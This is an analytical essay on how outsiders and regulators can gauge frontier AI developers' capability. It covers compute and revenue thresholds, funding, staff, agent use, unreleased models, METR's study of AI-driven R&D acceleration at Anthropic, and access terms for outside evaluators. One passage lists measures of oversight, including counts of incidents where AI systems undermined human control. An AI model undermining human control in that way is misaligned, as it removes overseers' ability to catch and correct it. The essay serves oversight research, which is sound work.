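GPT-5 is an example of a leading model that may have been close to the Californian threshold. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, which buys about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the price used above. A fifth of that, as an estimate for GPT-5, is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the European threshold but slightly under the Californian one. This estimate is far too rough to establish whether GPT-5 crossed the Californian threshold, so outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI's own count.

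Both laws allow for some of this. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The European Commission can change its threshold, and developers can argue that a model above it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, such as a small but very capable one. But it needs evidence of what the model can do, and by the time that evidence exists, the developer has already trained the model.

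## How well do funding and headcount indicate capability?

Before developers had much to test, project size was one of the few things outsiders could compare. In 2017, Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to find every active project working towards AGI for the institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He searched the web, earlier technical surveys and several years of the field's main journal and conference proceedings, and found 45 projects in 30 countries.

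Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the search with two more sources, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They also concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first survey had missed 25, all of them small or medium-sized.

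The researchers sorted the projects into five size bands, mainly by full-time staff. Projects with about five people or fewer counted as small, and those with about 50 or more counted as large. Funding, publications and progress could move a project up or down. If a project didn't list its staff, the researchers looked for them on LinkedIn, and if a company also did other work, they tried to include only the AGI part. Only four projects were large: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Swiss-based projects that aimed to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

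DeepMind and OpenAI are still at the frontier, while neither of the brain projects has produced a frontier model. But the survey missed most of today's other leaders. Of the eight developers compared earlier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), four (Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek) didn't exist in 2020. Facebook, now Meta, was on the list with at most a medium-sized project. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Alibaba and Amazon carefully and found no AGI projects at either. Alibaba now makes the Qwen models, and Amazon has released the best American open-weight model.

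These misses came mainly from a rule that excluded groups working only on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to study one by one, and they would have dominated the results. The researchers also classed Google Brain as mainly a narrow AI project, although its staff had helped invent the transformer. So the survey's measure of size worked better than its definition of an AGI project. The researchers warned that size might be "an imperfect or even misleading proxy" for a project's ability to build AGI.

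All six China-based projects in Baum's 2017 survey were small, but he rightly warned that some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

### Several kinds of money

Reports about a developer's money can refer to different things. Funds raised are what investors have put in, but Epoch AI's *AI companies* database also includes loans and large sales of existing shares. When employees sell their shares to investors, the company receives nothing, so adding up every recorded round can overstate what it has to spend.

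A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, while revenue is what customers pay it. News reports often give annualised revenue instead, which is typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this can be very different from the revenue it received over the year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion, but Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its annualised revenue at the end of that year at $9 billion. Research spending, which pays for experiments, training runs and researchers, is the closest of these measures to capability, but companies publish it least often.

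The choice matters a lot when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $852bn (March 2026) | $965bn (May 2026) | 0.9 |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13bn | $4.5bn | 2.9 |
| Total spending, 2025 | $34bn | about $9.7bn | 3.5 |
| Spending on rented compute, 2025 | $16.3bn | $6.8bn | 2.4 |
| Compute in use, December 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 1.5 |

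One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The valuations come from Futurum. OpenAI's revenue and total spending come from Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The compute spending and Anthropic's revenue come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the compute in use comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's total spending is the least certain figure. It is the sum of the company's 2025 revenue and a projected loss of $5.2 billion that Epoch AI took from press reports, and the two companies' totals may follow different accounting rules.

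OpenAI was either slightly smaller than Anthropic or three and a half times as large, depending on the measure. Yet their best models were less than a point apart on the ECI in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts the growth of compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At those rates, the ratio of OpenAI's compute spending to Anthropic's would fall from 2.4 to 1.8 in a year.

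Valuation is an especially poor input indicator because it is partly a forecast. Investors consider how good a company's models are when they decide what to pay, so using valuation to predict model quality is circular. Valuation can also fall because a developer is spending more on research inputs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

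Rising valuations can make a company's accounts look worse. Anthropic recorded a paper loss of about $80 billion because it owed investors notes that could convert into shares, and those notes became more valuable as its shares rose. Mowshowitz (2026) explains this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drawing on the company's IPO prospectus.

### From money to models

Funding takes time to improve capability. It buys chips and pays salaries, then researchers use the chips for experiments and training runs, some of which produce a better model. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, which closed on 28 May 2026, came too late to pay for Claude Fable 5. ProPakistani reports that less than three weeks after the round closed, that model put the company at the top of the ECI for the first time in over a year.

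According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. It had therefore spent only about $10 billion of investors' money on the models it had released by then, and customers had paid for much of the remaining cost. The unspent $131 billion could pay for future models, so the total a developer has raised indicates more about what it might do next than about what it can do now.

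Spending on infrastructure takes longer to have an effect. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, but Axios notes that some of this goes towards data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity. Even finished chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale.

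Much of the compute goes to serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in research compute was therefore probably smaller than its lead in total compute. A company with a popular free chatbot can spend billions more than its rivals without training a better model.

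Developers also pay different prices for compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on rented compute but had 68% as much compute at the end of the year. This may be because its spending came late in the year, and because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which may be cheaper. More recently, the research firm Sacra reports, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed its falling profit margin primarily to $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term compute. If a developer has to pay higher prices for additional compute, doubling its budget gets it less than twice as many chips.

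A developer may also own chips that it doesn't use. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's spending on computing can therefore help its rivals train their models.

Finally, a company can pay for chips and high salaries and still get less out of them than a more skilled team would.

### Who counts as staff

Developers rarely say how many of their employees do research. *OpenAI Doubles Down*, by Editor J, cites a Financial Times report from March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The planned jobs include roles in product, engineering, research and sales.

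If the share of researchers fell from 30% to 20% as the company grew from 4,500 to 8,000 people, total staff would rise by 78%, but the number of researchers would rise by only 19%, from 1,350 to 1,600. These shares are invented, but a shift in this direction is plausible. Epoch AI found that growth in AI companies' job postings was particularly concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. Job postings are weak evidence of who already works at a company, because a team with 20 open positions could be large or brand new.

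Staff counts are even harder to compare when one developer is a division of a larger company. Google DeepMind can rely on Google's lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, while OpenAI has to employ its own. Developers also outsource different work. At the time of Epoch's analysis, OpenAI had 21 open positions related to designing its own chips, and Anthropic had none because it had no such project.

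Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,000 in June 2026 and notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue was similar. The comparison suggests that Anthropic earns a lot per employee, but it is weak evidence of the quality of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI warns that AI companies' reported staff and revenue figures often come from different dates, and that a newly reported staff count may already be months old.

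### Six developers compared

The table below combines the most recent figures that are roughly comparable. The compute estimates are Epoch AI's, with 90% ranges in brackets, and the scores are for each developer's best model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. The staff numbers come from *OpenAI Doubles Down* and Mentat and are the least reliable figures in the table. Anthropic's funding figure is a total from Mowshowitz, while OpenAI's covers a single round. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

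| Developer | Total staff | Funds raised | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100e) | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 4,500 (March 2026) | $122bn in one round (March 2026) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | – | part of Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | about 5,000 (June 2026) | $141bn in total (October 2026) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | part of Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 155.2 |
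| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | – | part of SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 156.2 |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | 157.3 |

Three of the six developers belong to larger companies and depend mainly on their parents for money, so "funds raised" doesn't describe what they can spend. Only two of the six have a usable staff count, and those counts are too similar to explain much about differences in capability.

Meta has weaker results than other rich developers. It had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, but its best model scored 7.3 points lower, or about six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 9 points, so Anthropic's extra compute would account for less than one point of the gap. Their estimate is for training compute rather than a developer's whole supply, but the score gap is too large for this to matter much.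 SpaceXAI scored a point higher than Meta with about 60% of the compute, though a one-point lead is well within the uncertainty.

Moonshot is a small developer with a strong model. Its Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI hasn't published a comparable compute estimate for Moonshot, but revenue gives an idea of how large the Chinese developers are. Epoch reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If revenue were split equally within each group, each Chinese company would earn about 3% as much as each American one. However, Moonshot's models may have benefited more from benchmark-targeted training, so the index may overstate their capability.

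The choice of date can change which developer ranks first. In November 2025, a month before the date of the compute estimates, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record in Epoch AI's data. Google then had roughly as much compute as OpenAI, so a table from that month would have made compute look like a better guide to capability. The scores for Google and Meta are also out of date. On *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from the data company Surge AI, Meta's newer Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The test is narrow and all its scores are low, but the result is a reason not to assume that Meta is still last.

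A rank correlation would make this evidence look more precise than it is. The funding and staff columns are mostly empty, and the compute estimates are eight months older than the scores. With only five developers, a rank correlation of 0.6 or more would occur about one time in six even if compute and scores were unrelated.

### When agents do some of the work

Staff numbers are becoming a less reliable measure of how much work a research group can do, as researchers give more of their work to AI agents. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, based on an eight-hour day. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was making the case for the company's business, but she adds that people still set research priorities and judge the results.

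It would be wrong to conclude that the research staff had become four times as large. An agent-workday measures effort, and an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment has made no progress. Let v be the value of an agent-workday compared with a human workday, and let s be the share of their time that people spend instructing agents and checking their work. The output for each human workday, compared with a team without agents, is then

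output = (1 − s) + 3.1 × v

| Value of an agent-workday (v) | No supervision (s = 0) | 30% of time on supervision (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4.10 | 3.80 |

The same 3.1 could mean almost no gain or nearly four times the output, depending on v and s, which OpenAI hasn't published. The value of v probably varies widely between tasks, since OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours. It could be higher than one for some work, because agents often finish tasks faster than people do.

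These ratios also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If agent-workdays grew that fast, 3.1 in August would become about 12 in October. But that value can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or give agents longer tasks, so it may not grow at the same rate as agent-workdays, and it is even less likely to match the growth in useful results.

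Agents also make headcount more dependent on compute. A developer can add human researchers only as fast as it can hire them, but it can add agents whenever it has spare chips. With 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, a team of 15 produces about 60 workdays of activity a day, more than the 50 people that Fitzgerald and colleagues required for a large project. Two developers with 5,000 employees each could therefore do very different amounts of research if one had twice as much compute to run agents. To compare them, outsiders would need to know how many researchers each company has, how much compute it uses for agents, and how often the agents' work is useful.

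### Laws based on a company's size

Size can still be useful for deciding which developers should face the closest legal oversight. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested in 2020 that policymakers might focus on the larger projects, because the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

California's SB 53 uses revenue, along with training compute, to decide which developers face its strictest duties. These duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of how they assessed the risks of using their own models internally.

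A size test like this spares start-ups the cost of the strictest duties, even if they are above the compute threshold. Accountants already measure revenue, so regulators don't have to invent a new measure or keep changing it as algorithms improve. Supporters of size-based rules also argue that many risks come from the organisation rather than a single model. For example, a company might protect its models badly against theft or give AI agents too much freedom in its own research. Rules for the whole company can cover these problems before the company releases anything.

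The main objection to a revenue threshold is that a company can develop a dangerous model without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Money from investors isn't revenue, so such a company could train a very capable model and still fall below the threshold.

Revenue also lags behind capability. Futurum gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December. If it grew at a steady percentage rate in between, revenue for the year was roughly

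(1,000 − 87) / ln(1,000 / 87) ≈ $370 million

SB 53's revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year. If the law had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been below the threshold all year, although it was already a leading developer and its annualised revenue reached $9 billion by the end of the year. Using revenue from the most recent quarter would mostly fix this.

Accounting rules can also determine whether a company exceeds a revenue threshold. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the full amount as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share when Microsoft sold access to its models, according to Epoch AI. A company with $600 million of such sales and no other income would exceed California's threshold under Anthropic's method, but would report only $120 million under OpenAI's earlier method.

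A threshold based on research spending would include well-funded companies without products. But regulators would have to define research spending, which is difficult when the same chips train models one week and serve customers the next. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold would need regular updates as algorithms improve.

Either kind of test depends on accounts that regulators can check. The accounts of the two best-known American developers are becoming easier to check. Anthropic has published its prospectus, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI has taken the first step towards selling shares to the public, which would require it to publish audited accounts. Private developers don't have to publish theirs, and large companies such as Google and Meta can report their AI spending together with their other spending.

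## What can outsiders learn about models that have not been released?

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Public scores therefore lag behind the capability of a developer's best models. For example, the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders couldn't test it. The size of the lag depends on how long a developer waits to release a model and how fast its models improve in the meantime.

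### How long models stay inside

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), and released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. It announced o3's first results on 20 December 2024 and released that model almost four months later, in April 2025. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026), so a working version existed at least two weeks earlier. Anthropic's staff may have had it for much longer.

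These dates mark different events, and three cases are too few for an average, but a delay of several months is clearly possible. If the frontier moves 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a four-month delay hides almost five points of progress, nearly the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in September. If two developers are equally capable, but one releases its models after a month and the other after four, the second would appear three months, or 3.5 points, behind.

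### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

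METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, training compute, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But it never tried the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try them, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

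The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and Anthropic has published the results in its system cards. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the index probably includes a larger set of internal benchmarks. Private tests are harder for other companies to train on, but outsiders can't recalculate the index or check whether its tests suit Anthropic's models. Todd also says that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index, so the choice of benchmarks may affect how large an advance looks.

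METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from when most Anthropic employees could use it. From October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As with the ECI's units, steady progress looks like acceleration if the scale stretches near the top.

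Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish, so the public data alone support the conclusion less strongly than the headline suggests.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI it would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but it thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another described trying many more ideas, including experiments people used to skip because they took a day or two to set up.

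### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose when a redaction affected its conclusions, so readers can see where evidence is missing but can't check it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The redactions make this finding, which may be the most important for forecasters, one of the hardest to assess.

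Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research is useful to any competitor. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

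Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Another dispute shows how much a public summary can leave out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered this more likely too high than too low but still thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

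The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so no analysis of the index alone could show whether the true figure has reached 2. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

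### A faster pace or one big jump?

The rise in AECI scores could also come partly from a single large advance. Claude Mythos was much stronger than the Opus models before it, and a straight line fitted across a jump is steeper than the trend on either side. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well.

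| Analysis | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, change of slope ten weeks after an early Mythos | 1.69 |

Unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Mythos was a jump and that the pace didn't otherwise change, which one could argue from public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But they don't rule out a jump together with a smaller change of pace.

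The two readings give different forecasts. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast adds 28.5 points over the next year, while one 1.63 times as fast adds about 24.5. The difference is a little over three months of progress at the old pace. dprkay suspects both readings are partly right, and that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old one only recently.

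Training compute doesn't settle the question either. METR found that compute didn't grow faster, so it looked elsewhere for a lasting change of pace. But Anthropic could have spent an unusually large share of its compute on Mythos and less on the Opus models released around the same time, which would produce a jump without changing the overall trend.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's speed-up may have resulted from large-scale reasoning training that began later than OpenAI's.

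If Anthropic adopted reasoning training late, that would help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Late reasoning training also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the private evidence, attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI. The next year of scores should help distinguish the two explanations, since a late catch-up would give Anthropic a faster but steady pace, whereas AI that keeps improving AI research should make the pace rise further.

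dprkay also used the chart to estimate how far internal models differ from public ones. Two unreleased models share dates with released ones, and the scores in each pair are 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. It doesn't include the wait between giving a model to employees and releasing it, which adds almost five points for every two months at this pace. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the same release delay now hides twice as much.

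### How much of the research is automated?

An index of finished models can't separate the work of AI from the work of new staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for this and for its effects on human oversight. Each has weaknesses, so they recommend reading several together. The list includes these:

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
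| Tests of AI research skills | Which research tasks AI could take over |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | How AI performs against people on the same research work |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers believe they work |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people still do the work or mostly direct and check it |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences decisions that people used to make alone |
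| Researcher headcount | Whether a company needs fewer people for its research |
| Distribution of compute | How much computing power goes to each activity |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing |
| Reviews of past oversight | How often AI's errors got past human checks |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI systems undermined human control |
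| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems may do inside the company |

Developers have published some figures of this kind, but mostly those that are easy to collect. Staff surveys are especially weak evidence. Anthropic relied partly on its survey of 16 researchers to assess the risk from automated R&D posed by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about this risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence.

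In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may also mean different things by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a fourfold gain in this strict sense very unlikely.

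Counting code can also mislead, because agents may write longer code for the same task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' effective output if each line is as good and as concise as before. That condition is doubtful, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

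Cotra works in the other direction, from the speed of progress to the speed of researchers. Suppose half of all progress comes from better software and half from more compute. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so their labour has to speed up even more:

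labour speed-up = (software speed-up)^(1/w)

Here w is the weight of labour, as opposed to experiments, in producing better software. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so w = ½ and the exponent is 2. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a software speed-up of two to three times, which requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that the labour speed-up required today is about ten times.

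Her guess is close to the 12 from the staff's emoji poll, but the match is weak support for either number because the calculation is very sensitive to w. With a threefold software speed-up, the labour speed-up is about 5 if w is two-thirds and 27 if w is one-third.

Spending is easier to check than opinion. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 a day of computing to run agents, and one at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day (an invented figure), agents account for about 13% of the combined cost at the median and 64% at the 90th percentile. The trend in this share would be informative, but cheaper computing lowers it even when agents do more of the work. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday can instead overstate what agents contribute,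 because it includes useless effort. A person also had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

Companies won't want to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps release totals for the whole industry. Those totals would help measure automation in general, but outsiders still couldn't tell which developer was ahead.

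### Who gets to look

The terms of outside evaluations have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic then announced employee-like access for six METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described its own arrangement, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

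| Evaluation | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Acceleration study, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
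| Anthropic's arrangement of October 2026 | Employee-like access for six METR staff | No veto; narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's arrangement of November 2026 | Four assessors, each with an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Employee-like access is more useful than a fixed scope for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. An assessor with a fixed scope may notice something worrying outside it and have no right to investigate. But OpenAI's four assessors bring more kinds of expertise, and a company can't satisfy all four by keeping good relations with one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on more limited terms than METR's.

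It is hard to tell in advance whether redactions will be as narrow as promised. Anthropic still regards compute and training information as commercially sensitive, which is much of what an evaluator needs to explain why progress is speeding up. Delays matter more when progress is fast. When models improve by 29 points a year, a report delayed by two months describes models almost five points below the current ones.

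Evaluators may face pressure from their need for access as well as from money. Anthropic wants them to hold no equity in the companies they assess, and METR took no fee for its study. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A developer would find it harder to replace a critic quietly if there were several evaluators.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects to any reliance on confidential audits. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on the rules, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. This is a strong objection to treating METR's "twice as fast" as an established measurement, but a weaker one to the access itself, since outsiders would otherwise have known only what Anthropic chose to publish.

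### What counts as "much stronger"?

Some proposed rules would depend on measurements of unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Regulators would need an agreed measure of "much stronger", and an index like AECI is an obvious candidate.

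If the limit were five points, a developer gaining 29 points a year would reach it about every nine weeks, so one waiting period would hardly end before the next began. A developer gaining points half as fast would take about four months. The rule would therefore slow a fast developer much more than a slow one, which may be the intention.

A developer could also avoid the rule by building a series of models, each four points better than the last. To prevent this, regulators could compare each new model with the last one that had to wait. Measurement error could still put a model on the wrong side of a five-point limit. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, for example, extends about three points either way. Saturated benchmarks would also make a new model look like a smaller advance than it is, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

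The waiting period also needs a starting date that outsiders can verify. The release date is too late, because employees may have used the model for months by then. The date when most employees first got access would work better, but only someone who can see the company's records could check it.
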